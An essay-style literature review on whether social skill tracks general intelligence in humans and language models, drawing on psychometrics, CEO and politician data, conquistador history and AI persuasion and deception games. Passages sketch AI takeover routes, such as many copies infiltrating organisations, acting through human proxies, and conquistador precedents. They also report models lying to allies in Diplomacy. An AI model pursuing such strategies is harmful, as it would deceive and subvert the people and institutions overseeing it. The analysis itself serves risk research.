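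The emotional abilities also share something beyond g. In the same model, perceiving, understanding and managing emotions load on emotional intelligence at an average of 0.88, and emotional intelligence loads on g at 0.70. The emotional abilities therefore have an average indirect loading on g of about 0.62 (0.88 × 0.70). If g were all they shared, they would correlate with one another at less than 0.4, but in the model they correlate at nearly 0.8. This suggests that emotional intelligence depends heavily on g but is also partly a separate ability.

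### What the loadings mean for one person

Suppose a woman is two standard deviations above average on g, which corresponds to an IQ of 130. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average.) With a loading of 0.80, we would expect her emotional intelligence to be 0.80 × 2 = 1.6 standard deviations above average. Among people with her level of g, emotional intelligence varies around that value with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.80²) = 0.6. To be below average in emotional intelligence, she would have to be more than 1.6 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 2.7 of these smaller standard deviations below the expected value. If abilities follow a bell curve, the chance of that is about 0.4%.

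Now suppose we have only her scores on two actual tests, which correlate at 0.30. We would expect her emotional score to be just 0.6 standard deviations above average, and the chance that it is below average rises to 26%. The table applies the same calculation to other correlations.

| Correlation | What it describes | Expected emotional score of someone 2 standard deviations above average in general ability | Chance of being below average |
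|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Two actual tests (illustrative) | +0.6 | 26% |
| 0.38 | One emotional and one cognitive test, average in Evans and colleagues | +0.8 | 21% |
| 0.52 | Total scores on all the emotional and all the cognitive tests, calculated from the same data | +1.0 | 11% |
| 0.70 | Loading in Evans and colleagues | +1.4 | 2.5% |
| 0.80 | Loading in MacCann and colleagues | +1.6 | 0.4% |

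Three of these rows come from the same 830 people. The average correlation between their actual scores was 0.38, and the loading is higher, at 0.70, for two reasons. First, measurement error lowers the correlation between scores. A test's reliability is roughly the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people, and it was 0.59 for the photographs of eyes and 0.81 for verbal reasoning. Dividing the correlation of 0.39 between these two tests by √(0.59 × 0.81) gives 0.56, an estimate of what the correlation would be if both were perfectly reliable. Second, the emotional intelligence factor includes only what the three emotional tests have in common, so it leaves out any skill specific to reading eyes.

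People on both sides can therefore cite the same study. Those who think social skill is part of intelligence can cite the loadings and say that socially inept geniuses are rare, while those who think the two are separate can point out that about a fifth of very bright people would score below average on a typical emotional test. The loadings are better evidence about whether the abilities have a common source, because measurement error makes any two abilities look more separate than they are. The lower correlations are better for predicting how a particular person will score. They also reflect skills specific to one test, such as reading people's eyes, which could be very useful to a negotiator.

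Even if g and emotional intelligence had a correlation of 0.80, someone who only just makes the top one in a thousand on g would have about a 15% chance of also being in the top one in a thousand for emotional intelligence. People who are high on one ability therefore need not be high on the other, even though the two are related.

A single loading can also hide differences between emotional skills. Simonet, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *How Multidimensional Is Emotional Intelligence?*, analysed another test, the Geneva Emotional Competence Test, and found that skill at regulating one's own emotions was independent of general ability. It was also the only emotional skill with enough reliable variation of its own to justify a separate score. If this is right, the warehouse negotiator's intelligence may help her work out why the seller is anxious but do little to help her keep her temper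 when he insults her.

### How the tests decide which answers are correct

The answer to a sum is correct whatever mathematicians think of it, but it is less clear what makes "slightly embarrassed" the correct description of a face. Mayer, Salovey and Caruso, who developed the original MSCEIT, first proposed letting the general public decide, and later recommended a panel of experts. If 81% of the experts chose an answer, a test-taker who chose it received 0.81 of a point.

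Critics objected that scoring answers by their agreement with experts rewards conformity. Suppose a photograph shows a man with a tight smile. Most of the experts see embarrassment, but one test-taker correctly sees relief and loses marks for it. Scoring this way could also inflate the correlation with g, if bright people are simply better at learning what educated people say about feelings.

Other ways of deciding the correct answers also have problems. Researchers could ask the chair what he was feeling, but he might give an idiosyncratic answer, and many questions about emotions don't concern a real person. They could take the answers from a psychological theory, but any mistakes in the theory would become mistakes in the scoring.

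*Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* (Mayer, Caruso and colleagues, 2025) describes a revision of the test that tries to fix this. Eight psychologists who had published research on the subject received manuals summarising the relevant studies. They judged every possible answer and then discussed their disagreements. Questions they still couldn't agree on were dropped. This ties the answers more closely to evidence, but people still can't score higher by reading others better than the panel does. Dropping disputed questions may also have removed some on which an exceptional reader of people would have stood out.

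The new test is also least precise for high scorers, who matter most to a discussion of exceptional social skill. A score of 130 could reflect a true ability anywhere from about 115 to 145, while a score of 85 has a margin of only about 9 points either way. Mayer and colleagues examined the test's internal structure and its agreement with the old version but did not compare it with tests of general intelligence, so their results don't show whether the new scoring would change the loading on g.

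There is some reason to think the loading would stay high. One of the tests Evans and colleagues used takes its correct answers from a theory of emotion, and another takes them from experts' ratings, yet their result was close to that of MacCann and colleagues. If the high loading came only from how the tests were scored, different scoring methods would be unlikely to produce such similar results.

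Asking people to rate themselves doesn't solve the problem. Mayer and colleagues had 3,000 Americans and Canadians take the test and also say how well statements such as "I am an expert at reading other people's emotions" described them. People who thought they were good at reading emotions did no better on the test than people who didn't (the correlation between ratings and scores was −0.07).

### Whether manipulative people are cleverer

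Research on manipulative personalities relies heavily on such self-descriptions. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) tested two opposite hypotheses. The "evil genius" hypothesis is that highly intelligent people are more exploitative, perhaps because they can better avoid the consequences of behaving badly. The other is that less intelligent people turn to manipulation because they struggle to succeed by more respectable means.

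The researchers pooled 48 samples with 10,313 people, nearly all in the United States and Canada, to test how intelligence correlates with Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy (a callous and impulsive disposition). The average correlations ranged from −0.05 to 0.03, which supports neither hypothesis. Machiavellianism correlated very slightly with higher intelligence among students (0.08) and with lower intelligence outside universities (−0.04).

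The later review *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* found a correlation of 0.02 between Machiavellianism and intelligence, based on 1,901 people, with a margin of error from −0.02 to 0.07. It also found a small negative correlation between psychopathy and intelligence, which came from the impulsive and criminal side of the trait. The side that includes superficial charm and manipulativeness was unrelated to intelligence.

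Stanek and Ones (2023), in *Intelligence-Personality Relations*, also found practically no correlation between Machiavellianism and general mental ability (0.01 across 17 samples). They did find a correlation with fluid intelligence, but in only three samples with 1,070 people. It was 0.15 between actual scores and 0.20 after correcting for the tests' unreliability. For inductive reasoning, the part of fluid intelligence used to work out a rule from examples, the correlation was 0.10 across four samples with 72,153 people.

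These figures are weak evidence that schemers reason slightly better than other people, because Stanek and Ones also report positive correlations for a trait they call "non-manipulative", which ought to be close to the opposite of Machiavellianism. That trait correlates at 0.07 with fluid intelligence (from 53 samples) and at 0.06 with inductive reasoning (from 132 samples). Good reasoners can't be both more and less manipulative than everyone else, so these small correlations probably depend on which questionnaires and samples the studies used.

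Machiavellianism has a clearer relationship with emotional intelligence. Miao and colleagues found that more Machiavellian people do worse on tests of emotional intelligence, with a correlation of −0.31 after correcting for measurement error. The trait accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in emotional intelligence. For psychopathy, the correlation was −0.21.

One explanation is that manipulative people are worse at reading others, and another is that they care less. *Cold hearts and dark minds* (Shukla and Upadhyay, 2025) combined 14 studies that used empathy questionnaires. More Machiavellian people reported feeling other people's emotions noticeably less (−0.29) but understanding them only slightly less (−0.09). Self-reports of empathy measure motivation better than skill, so even the smaller figure may partly reflect a lack of interest.

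The tests' definition of emotional intelligence could also lower manipulative people's scores. In the model behind the MSCEIT, managing emotions means regulating them for the well-being of oneself and others. A test-taker can earn marks for knowing how to calm an angry colleague but may earn none for knowing how to make him angrier just before a vote, although this also takes an understanding of emotions.

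Questionnaires about Machiavellianism ask people to admit to being manipulative, and a skilled manipulator applying for a job would have good reason to lie. The questionnaires may therefore miss some of the people who would be most useful for judging whether cunning correlates with intelligence.

### Evidence from the brain

In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient they called EVR, who had lost parts of both frontal lobes in an operation to remove a tumour. His IQ remained well above average, but afterwards he put his savings into a business with a partner he had been warned about, and went bankrupt. He also lost several jobs and divorced twice. Yet when researchers described social problems to him, he could suggest sensible ways to deal with them.

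EVR's case is strong evidence that good social judgement in daily life requires something that IQ tests don't measure. It is weaker evidence for a mechanism specific to social judgement, because EVR also struggled with decisions that had little to do with other people, such as choosing a restaurant, which could take him hours.

Studies of larger groups find more overlap. *Searching for the neural correlates of emotional intelligence* (Martín-Aguiar, Fernández-Berrocal and Megías-Robles, 2026) reviews 34 studies, including one from 2014 in which Aron Barbey and colleagues tested 152 American veterans with brain injuries. Veterans with lower scores on the MSCEIT tended to have damage in a wide network that included areas involved in language and deliberate reasoning as well as social judgement, and the fibres that connect them. Barbey and colleagues concluded that emotional and general intelligence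 rely on many of the same brain systems.

Damage to a brain area that two abilities share can impair both, even if they are separate abilities. Each area contains millions of neurons, and neighbouring groups of them may do different jobs.

Brain damage can also affect some parts of emotional intelligence more than others. Martín-Aguiar and colleagues describe a comparison of 17 veterans with damage to the upper outer part of the frontal lobes, 21 with damage to the lower middle part, and 29 with no brain injury. Damage to the upper outer part was associated with lower scores for perceiving emotions and using them in thought, while damage to the lower middle part was associated with lower scores for understanding and managing emotions. These groups are small, and all the veterans were men in their late fifties, but the results suggest that a person could perceive emotions well and still manage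 them badly.

Autism research also suggests that working out what others believe takes more than general ability. In 1985 Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith showed children a scene with two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. When asked where Sally would look for the marble, 16 of the 20 autistic children pointed to the box. Twelve of the 14 children with Down syndrome correctly pointed to the basket, although they had scored lower than the autistic children on tests of general mental ability.

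Four of the autistic children passed, so the result doesn't mean that autistic people lack theory of mind altogether. Later studies found that autistic children with stronger verbal skills are more likely to pass. General ability may give them another way to reach the answer.

Some social difficulties also depend on who is talking to whom. In a 2020 experiment by Catherine Crompton and colleagues, chains of autistic adults passed along a story as accurately as chains of non-autistic adults, but chains that mixed the two groups lost more details. A person who seems socially unskilled in one group may do well in another, and a single score for social ability would not show that difference.

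In humans, social and general ability seem to rely on partly different mechanisms that overlap a good deal. This doesn't show which ability an AI would acquire first, or which does more to help people gain power.

### From understanding people to manipulating them

A larger gap in the tests is that hardly any of them require a person to influence anybody. A multiple-choice question supplies the possible responses, and the character in it never reacts to the one chosen. The warehouse negotiator has to think of her own responses while hiding how much she wants the building, and change her plan if the seller laughs at her offer. EVR could give good answers to hypothetical problems and still fail in real situations, so we can't assume that people who do well on such tests can use what they know.

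Conversely, a swindler may have learned by practice which customers will pay, without being able to explain what they feel. He could do badly on a test of emotional understanding and still be dangerous to the kind of person he has learned to cheat.

In 2012 Gordon Wright, Christopher Berry and Geoffrey Bird tested deception more directly, with a game in which people lied or told the truth about their opinions while others tried to spot the lies. People who were good at spotting lies also tended to be good at telling them. Neither skill was related to scores on tests of intelligence or emotional ability. We would expect this result if deception were a separate talent, but with only 51 players the study could easily have missed a correlation of 0.30.

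A better study would have the same people bargain with, persuade and deceive many different opponents, some of whom had been warned. If the same few people kept winning, researchers could compare their results with their scores for general and emotional intelligence. Even that study would leave out much of what a long fraud requires, such as remembering what each victim was told, waiting months for the money, and noticing when a victim starts talking to the police.

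## Whether intelligence or social skill brings people to power

It is hard to test how well someone can influence other people, but researchers can take people who already have power and look up how they scored on tests when they were young. An online forum post, *Estimating Returns to Intelligence vs Numbers, Strength and Looks*, proposes this as a way to study the dangers of AI. The post notes that most arguments about AI taking over assume that control over the world rises rapidly with intelligence, and that nobody seems to have measured how rapidly. It suggests starting by comparing how intelligent successful politicians are with how tall or good-looking they are. The Swedish military had already collected much of the data.

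### Swedish chief executives

Between 1970 and 1996, the military examined nearly every Swedish man at about age 18. The examination took two days and included an interview with a psychologist and tests of reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer matched the results for 1.3 million men with company records from 2004 to 2010, when about 26,000 of them ran a company. The men were tested before their careers began, so running a company can't have raised their scores.

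The military's scale runs from 1 to 9, with an average of about 5 and a standard deviation of about 2. The table gives the average scores of several groups.

| Group | Cognitive ability | Non-cognitive ability |
|---|---|---|
| All men | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Chief executives of small companies | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| Chief executives of large companies | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Doctors | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| Engineers | 7.1 | 5.9 |
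| Lawyers | 6.7 | 6.1 |

Chief executives of large companies, defined as those with assets of more than 10 billion kronor (about $1.3 billion), were about as clever as engineers and a little less clever than doctors, but well ahead of both in non-cognitive ability. The median chief executive in this group was in the top 17% of men for cognitive ability, the top 8% for non-cognitive ability and the top 26% for height.

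The non-cognitive score came from the interview, in which the psychologist gave higher marks to men who were outgoing, independent, persistent and emotionally stable, and who showed initiative and a willingness to take responsibility. None of these traits requires the ability to persuade or deceive people, or to work out what they are thinking, so the score measures temperament more than social cunning. A calm and sociable 18-year-old might never notice that someone was hiding their plans from him. Some cunning may still have affected the score, since an interview rewards people who know how to make a good impression.

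Adams and colleagues also estimated how much each trait helped to predict which men became chief executives. Non-cognitive ability got 58% of the weight, cognitive ability 31% and height 12%. By these weights, an extra centimetre of height counted as much as about 0.9 IQ points. Height may partly reflect a healthy childhood, but it is hard to see how being tall helps anyone run a company, so height probably matters partly because the people who choose leaders favour tall men.

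The weights mostly describe small companies, since 84% of the chief executives ran one. Among men who were already chief executives, one standard deviation more cognitive ability was associated with about 13% higher pay, and one standard deviation more non-cognitive ability with about 11%.

On all three traits combined, the median chief executive of a large company was in the top 5% of men. But about 18,000 men in corporate management scored higher than that median. Only 74 of them were among the 148 large-company chief executives, so roughly one in 240 of these higher-scoring managers ran a large company.

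By the same figures, a man in the top 5% was roughly twenty times as likely to run a large company as a man in the other 95%. The traits greatly improved his chance, but it remained very small. Adams and colleagues suggest that experience, connections and luck account for much of the rest. They call the traits apparently necessary but not sufficient, but "necessary" is a little strong for intelligence, since one in twenty of the large-company chief executives had a cognitive score below that of the average man.

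### Politicians in Sweden and Finland

Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, used the same military records to study Swedish politicians. In 2011, male members of parliament averaged 6.4 for cognitive ability and doctors 7.4. To convert the politicians' score into standard deviations, we subtract the average of 5 and divide by 2, which gives 0.7, equivalent to an IQ of about 110. The doctors were 1.2 standard deviations above average, equivalent to about 118. (The politicians do better, at 6.7, when the researchers pool six elections.)

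Barak and Edelman cite this gap as a sign that leadership depends less on raw processing power. The gap is weak evidence, because medical schools choose students largely by their grades, which correlate with test scores, while voters and parties don't choose candidates this way. A better comparison is between politicians at different levels. Unsuccessful candidates for local councils averaged 5.5, elected councillors 5.9, mayors 6.2 and members of parliament 6.4, so politicians with higher scores did tend to reach higher office.

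Leadership scores also rose, from 5.5 for unsuccessful candidates to 6.6 for members of parliament. The two scores can diverge, as with university economists, who scored 7.0 for cognitive ability but only 5.9 for leadership. The military based the leadership score on an interview about social maturity, energy, intensity and emotional stability, and gave it only to men who scored at least 5 on the cognitive test. The interviewers also saw the cognitive result beforehand, which may have influenced their marks. The leadership score is therefore not cleanly separate from intelligence.

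Family connections don't explain most of this. Elected politicians also outscored their own brothers. The gap was 70% as large as the gap with the general population for cognitive ability, and 78% as large for leadership.

Finland also tests its conscripts, and its personality test separates traits that the Swedish interview combines. *Personality Traits and Cognitive Ability in Political Selection* (Jokela, Meriläinen and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary men with election candidates and elected politicians. Members of parliament were about three quarters of a standard deviation above average in verbal reasoning and two thirds in arithmetic, but only a quarter in puzzles about visual patterns. They were furthest above average in leadership motivation, or how much a person likes to take charge and influence others. They averaged 23.5 points out of 30, compared with 14.7 for all men, a gap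 of about 1.1 standard deviations.

Leadership motivation is a propensity, and it seems to matter most at the start of a political career. In local elections, where only about 1.8% of people stood, men whose leadership motivation was one standard deviation higher were 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points more likely to stand. Among candidates, arithmetic ability, energy and dutifulness helped men win, but leadership motivation did not.

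Members of parliament scored about 0.9 standard deviations above average on dutifulness, which is surprising given politicians' reputation for cunning. Dutifulness was measured with questions such as whether you would return the money if a shop gave you too much change. Perhaps voters can recognise honest people, or perhaps future politicians already knew at 18 how to sound honest. Jokela and colleagues checked a separate score designed to catch people who present themselves too favourably, and local politicians scored barely higher on it than other men. That makes the second explanation less likely, though a skilled liar might also know how to answer those questions.

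The Swedish and Finnish studies leave out women because neither country conscripted them. Both countries are also rich, stable democracies, and different abilities may matter where people gain power by bribery or violence.

### Experiments with managers

People who reach the top may differ from others because their traits help them lead, or because those traits appeal to whoever picks leaders. *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?* (Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 555 people at a British university that was designed to separate the two. Each manager led four different teams, each with two randomly assigned workers. The teams solved numerical, spatial and analytical problems, and the type they did worst on determined their score. Only the manager could see the score, but not which type of problem was lowering it, so the manager had to ask the workers how they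 were doing. The researchers predicted each team's score from its members' individual ability at the problems, and counted managers as good if their teams consistently scored higher than predicted.

In half of the sessions a lottery chose the managers, and in the other half the job went to those who wanted it most. Teams whose managers had wanted the job did 0.1 standard deviations worse. These managers also overestimated their social skills, as measured by a test of recognising emotions from photographs of eyes. Those of them who thought most highly of their social skills tended to be the worst managers.

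Among managers chosen by lottery, fluid intelligence and skill at allocating limited resources consistently predicted success. Neither the eyes test nor personality strongly predicted it. This seems to favour intelligence over social skill, but good managers did better partly by keeping their workers motivated, which mattered more than giving each worker the right task. They may have had a social skill that has little to do with reading eyes. The resource test also resembles a manager's job of deciding who does what, which would help it predict success. However, it also predicted performance outside the laboratory: store managers at a South American retailer who scored one standard deviation higher on the test performed 0.19 standard deviations better at work.

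Social ability was more closely linked to leadership skill in a second experiment. Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025), in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, had people lead groups of AI agents and groups of humans. People who led one kind of group well generally led the other well too. These good leaders scored higher on social intelligence, fluid intelligence and decision-making, asked more questions, and took turns more in conversation.

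This result doesn't show that an AI system could learn to lead humans by practising on other AI systems. It is a correlation among people, and the agents may lack the stubbornness that makes people difficult to lead.

The two experiments suggest that the people who seek authority are often not the people who use it well, and that intelligence helps people use authority well at least as clearly as it helps them seek it. Neither experiment tested how people get power over those who would rather not give it, because the workers had agreed to follow their manager and had no reason to plot against him.

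### From Swedish managers to AI systems

If many able people don't want power, the conscription data understate how much intelligence could help someone who does. Adams and colleagues doubt that this explains much in business, because thousands of able men chose careers in management but never ran a large company. The Finnish results give the explanation more support in politics. An AI set on gaining power might then do better than an equally able person chosen at random, though an equally capable AI with no such tendency might never try.

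The data also cover only the human range. Within that range, chief executives' pay kept rising roughly in line with cognitive ability even among the top 4% of men, which counts against the idea that extra intelligence soon becomes useless to a leader. But the rise is gentle. If each standard deviation adds 13% to pay, a chief executive ten standard deviations cleverer than another would earn about three and a half times as much, which is far from overwhelming power. A trend extended that far is unreliable, and a much more intelligent system could find routes to power that no chief executive has tried. But people who expect intelligence alone to bring overwhelming power need a reason to think the trend would change, because extending the Swedish figures doesn't lead to that conclusion.

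A talented manager has one career, and luck decides much of it. An AI system could run many copies, each working its way into a different organisation. If each copy had the same one-in-240 chance as the able Swedish managers, the chance of at least one success in a thousand independent attempts would be about 98%. The large role of luck is therefore much less reassuring when the same system can try repeatedly than when one clever person tries. The attempts wouldn't really be independent, though, because all the copies would share the same weaknesses, and one exposed copy could put every board of directors on its guard.

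An AI's speed helps less, because a career depends on other people's timetables. People's preference for tall leaders also suggests that they choose leaders partly for qualities an AI doesn't have. An AI can't meet voters in person, and in most places it can't legally hold office. Gaining power directly is therefore harder for an AI than for a person of equal ability, which gives the AI more reason to work through human proxies.

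### The conquistadors

Swedish executives rose through existing institutions, whereas a hostile AI might try to overthrow them. In a 2020 post, "Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover", Daniel Kokotajlo looked for people who had done that despite appearing weak. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and took the Aztec capital two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Between 1507 and 1515, Afonso de Albuquerque seized Hormuz, Goa and Malacca, ports that gave Portugal great power over trade in the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo concluded that a small group can sometimes conquer a large region quickly even if its technology and cunning are only somewhat better than its opponents'. An AI might therefore not need an enormous advantage.

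Critics replied that disease accounted for much of the conquerors' success. Smallpox swept through the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed the new emperor. An epidemic had probably also killed an earlier Inca emperor, whose sons were fighting a civil war when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo accepted part of this and added that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos. Disease can't explain Afonso's victories, because Asia already had the same illnesses as Europe. But he took ports rather than inland empires, and his ships carried heavy guns.

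Weapons mattered in the Americas too. Pizarro's men had horses and steel swords, which the Incas had never faced. To the extent that these advantages decided the outcome, the conquests are a precedent for an AI that wins by engineering and provide little evidence about social cunning.

Cortés's local allies are the best evidence for his cunning. Most of the soldiers who besieged the Aztec capital came from Tlaxcala and other peoples who hated Aztec rule, and Cortés had persuaded them to join him. But one could equally say that the Tlaxcalans used a few hundred well-armed foreigners to destroy an old enemy. Much of what we know about Cortés's cleverness comes from his own letters to the king of Spain, whose forgiveness he needed because he had disobeyed the governor of Cuba.

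Cortés's disobedience led to a fairer test of his social skill, because it set him against other Spaniards, over whom disease and steel gave him no advantage. In 1520 the governor sent Pánfilo de Narváez with a much larger force to arrest him. Cortés sent gold to some of Narváez's men, attacked at night, captured Narváez and talked most of the survivors into joining him. Surprise also helped, but his success is hard to explain without giving cunning a good deal of credit.

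Like Lenin and Napoleon, these conquerors are remembered because they succeeded. Narváez later led an expedition to Florida, and only four of the roughly 300 men he took inland survived.

The conquerors also often knew more about their victims than the victims knew about them. Pizarro could copy Cortés's trick of seizing the ruler, while the Inca emperor Atahualpa had apparently never heard of it and came to the meeting with thousands of mostly unarmed attendants. An AI trained on human writing would have a great deal of information about us. We are better informed than Atahualpa was, since people have been writing about AI takeovers for decades, but those warnings will also be in the AI's training data.

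## Whether AI systems' social understanding rises with their general ability

Language models get better at mathematics and programming with almost every release. If social skill is part of general intelligence, their understanding of people should improve at the same time, and the models that write the best proofs should also be the best at understanding the people on a hospital committee.

### Recognising emotions and responding to them

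In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six language models five tests that psychologists use on people. One question is about what Alfonso most likely feels when an unpleasant supervisor is leaving his workplace (relief). Another is about what to do when a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before your next meeting. Each model took every test ten times. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the original validation studies, many of whom were students.

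The models may have seen some of the questions during training, because three of the tests are available in full online. But they did best, at 86%, on a test whose copyright prevents researchers from reprinting the questions. GPT-4 also wrote new questions, most of which did not closely resemble any original. When 467 people took both versions of a test, GPT-4's questions were about as hard as the originals.

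More capable models did only slightly better. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, averaged 84%, while the older GPT-4 averaged 79%. On one of the two tests about handling other people's emotions, o1 scored 74% and GPT-4 scored 82%.

Like tests on humans, these multiple-choice tests have the weakness that nobody reacts to the answer. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, therefore tested conversation as well. They asked nine models questions about emotions and social situations, in English and Chinese, and had the models reply to people in distress. They compared the replies in pairs and gave each model an Elo rating, which rises when the model wins a comparison and falls when it loses. The table gives the English results.

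| Model | Questions answered correctly | Elo rating in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 1,041 |
| GPT-5 | 54% | 949 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 1,079 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 50% | 1,080 |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 1,089 |
| Kimi K2 | 47% | 1,263 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 44% | 1,164 |
| GLM-4.5 | 44% | 1,150 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40% | 891 |

GPT-5 came second on the questions and eighth in conversation. Excluding draws, it beat Kimi K2 in only 1.4% of their English comparisons. In one conversation in Chinese, a woman had cooked an anniversary dinner for her husband, who came home late without a gift, although he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. Doubao asked whether she had felt something stuck in her chest as she forced herself to smile through the meal. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then offered communication frameworks and a list of options.

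GPT-5 evidently recognised her feelings, so its low rating may reflect a tendency to give advice more than an inability to sympathise. It ranked second of the nine at helping English-speaking users regulate their emotions. Lv and colleagues think such differences depend on how companies train their models to behave, not just on size or general intelligence.

All nine models did poorly at identifying emotions that people were trying to hide, and none got more than 38% of them right in English. In one scene, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without explaining why, and the junior replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models answered that the junior employee felt aggrieved, but the answer key says he felt aversion or dissatisfaction. A hospital administrator would need to notice this kind of restrained annoyance in a committee meeting. But "aggrieved"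 isn't an absurd answer, and some of the answers marked wrong may only differ from the judgment of the people who wrote the key.

### From naming beliefs to using them

High scores on tests of theory of mind have also been followed by doubts. In 2024 Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-4 solved 75% of a set of false-belief puzzles like the one about Sally's marble, which is about as well as six-year-olds do. James Strachan and colleagues published a broader comparison with 1,907 people the same year. GPT-4 did at least as well as people at recognising false beliefs and hints, but worse at noticing tactless remarks, apparently because it tended not to commit to an answer.

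Tomer Ullman had already shown in 2023 that small changes to such puzzles could make an earlier model, GPT-3.5, fail. In one puzzle, a woman finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still answered that she believed it contained chocolate. It seemed to follow the puzzle's usual pattern without accounting for what she could see.

Later models handle many such changes, but a model could predict where Sally will look and still not know how to change her mind. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tests the ability to change minds with a game called MindGames. A persuader wants a target to choose proposal A over B and C. The target knows only some of the facts and prefers C at first, but would choose B if it knew them all. The persuader has to reveal the facts that make A look best and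 withhold the rest, without lying.

The target was a simple program that always chose the proposal that best suited its preferences, given the information it had. It answered questions truthfully but gave no information unless asked. The persuader could see the target's information and preferences in half of the games and had to ask about them in the other half.

When players could see what the target knew and wanted, OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of its games and people won 22%. When this information was hidden, people won 29%, 11 percentage points more than o1-preview. The model mostly began revealing facts straight away, without asking the target for this information.

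With help, o1-preview did much better. It won 60% of the hidden games after the researchers showed it an example of a successful conversation, and 80% when it had to choose on each turn between asking a question and revealing a fact. Each figure comes from only 20 games, but they suggest that the model could use the answers to its questions but tended not to ask them. A company that wanted a more persuasive model might be able to fix that with little effort.

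In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the game with o3, a more capable OpenAI model from April 2025. They also replaced the program with people, who had to pretend to hold assigned preferences and earned a bonus for choosing well.

| Persuader and target | Games won when the target's knowledge and preferences were hidden | Games won when they were visible |
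|---|---|---|
| People persuading the program | 29% | 22% |
| o3 persuading the program | 6% | 65% |
| People persuading people | 34% | 35% |
| o3 persuading people | 51% | 66% |

In the hidden games, o3 did no better against the program than a persuader who revealed facts at random. Against people, it did at least as well as human persuaders, though it averaged only about 0.4 questions per hidden game. Its lead of 51% to 34% could be due to chance, because each figure comes from just over 40 games. It also did well in a version where people kept their own opinions.

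One reason is that people help whoever is talking to them. They volunteer what they care about, and when two options seem equally good, they may choose the one the other person wants. The program would have accepted o3's proposal in only 2% of the same hidden conversations. Even so, the people almost never made a choice that was worse for them than the program's would have been.

These games separate two skills that the warehouse negotiator uses together, finding out what the seller needs and using that knowledge. General reasoning seems to help models a great deal with the second. Models that didn't reason at length, such as GPT-4o, won at most 20% of the visible games, compared with o1-preview's 78%, but did about as well as o1-preview in the hidden ones. An AI with a file on every member of the hospital committee might therefore lobby very effectively, but without the files it would talk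 too much instead of asking enough questions. Models newer than o3 may have learned to ask more questions.

### Playing against others

Some games test social cunning more directly, because opponents can lie, change sides and take revenge. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then move their armies at the same time, so any promise may be false. Meta's program Cicero played 40 online games against people in 2022 and finished in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. In 2019, a program called Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker without talking to them.

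Neither program could do anything except play its game. Machines can therefore become very good at making alliances or bluffing without general intelligence, at least within the rules of a single game. This counts against the idea that social skill and general intelligence must occur together, although both programs relied on planning methods that researchers had built for games.

In 2025, the media company Every had general-purpose models play Diplomacy against one another. o3 was the most successful player, largely because it deceived its allies. Claude Opus 4 tended not to lie and did worse as a result. o3 also won a poker tournament among chatbots that October, though luck has a large effect on results over a few thousand hands.

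In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves, and the others try to identify them through discussion and vote them out. GPT-5 came first among seven models in a Werewolf league that the start-up Foaster ran in 2025. Kimi K2, which was much better than GPT-5 at comforting people, finished well behind.

o3 and GPT-5 were also among the best models of their time at mathematics and programming, so rankings in these games seem to match general ability better than rankings in sympathetic conversation do. This makes sense if success in the games depends mostly on planning and keeping track of who said what. Willingness to lie also matters, as Claude's games of Diplomacy suggest, so a model may rank low without lacking skill. These leagues had no human players, so the results don't show how a model would do against an experienced human liar.

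The ability to deceive and the ability to detect deception may also develop at different rates. In 2025, Satvik Golechha and Adrià Garriga-Alonso had models play a text version of Among Us, a game in which impostors secretly kill their crewmates. Models trained with reinforcement learning were much better at deceiving others than at noticing deception.

### A general factor with few social tests

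Researchers have also applied Spearman's method to AI by treating each model as a test-taker. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, labelled reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting the next word). Reasoning and comprehension correlated at 0.51. *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) found a single factor that accounted for 85% of the variation in performance. A 2024 study by Ilić and Gilles Gignac put the figure at about 66% for 591 models.

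Newer studies also find one dominant factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models and found a general factor across ten standard benchmarks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor accounts for almost 70% of the variation, alongside up to two smaller factors. Among people, the g factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

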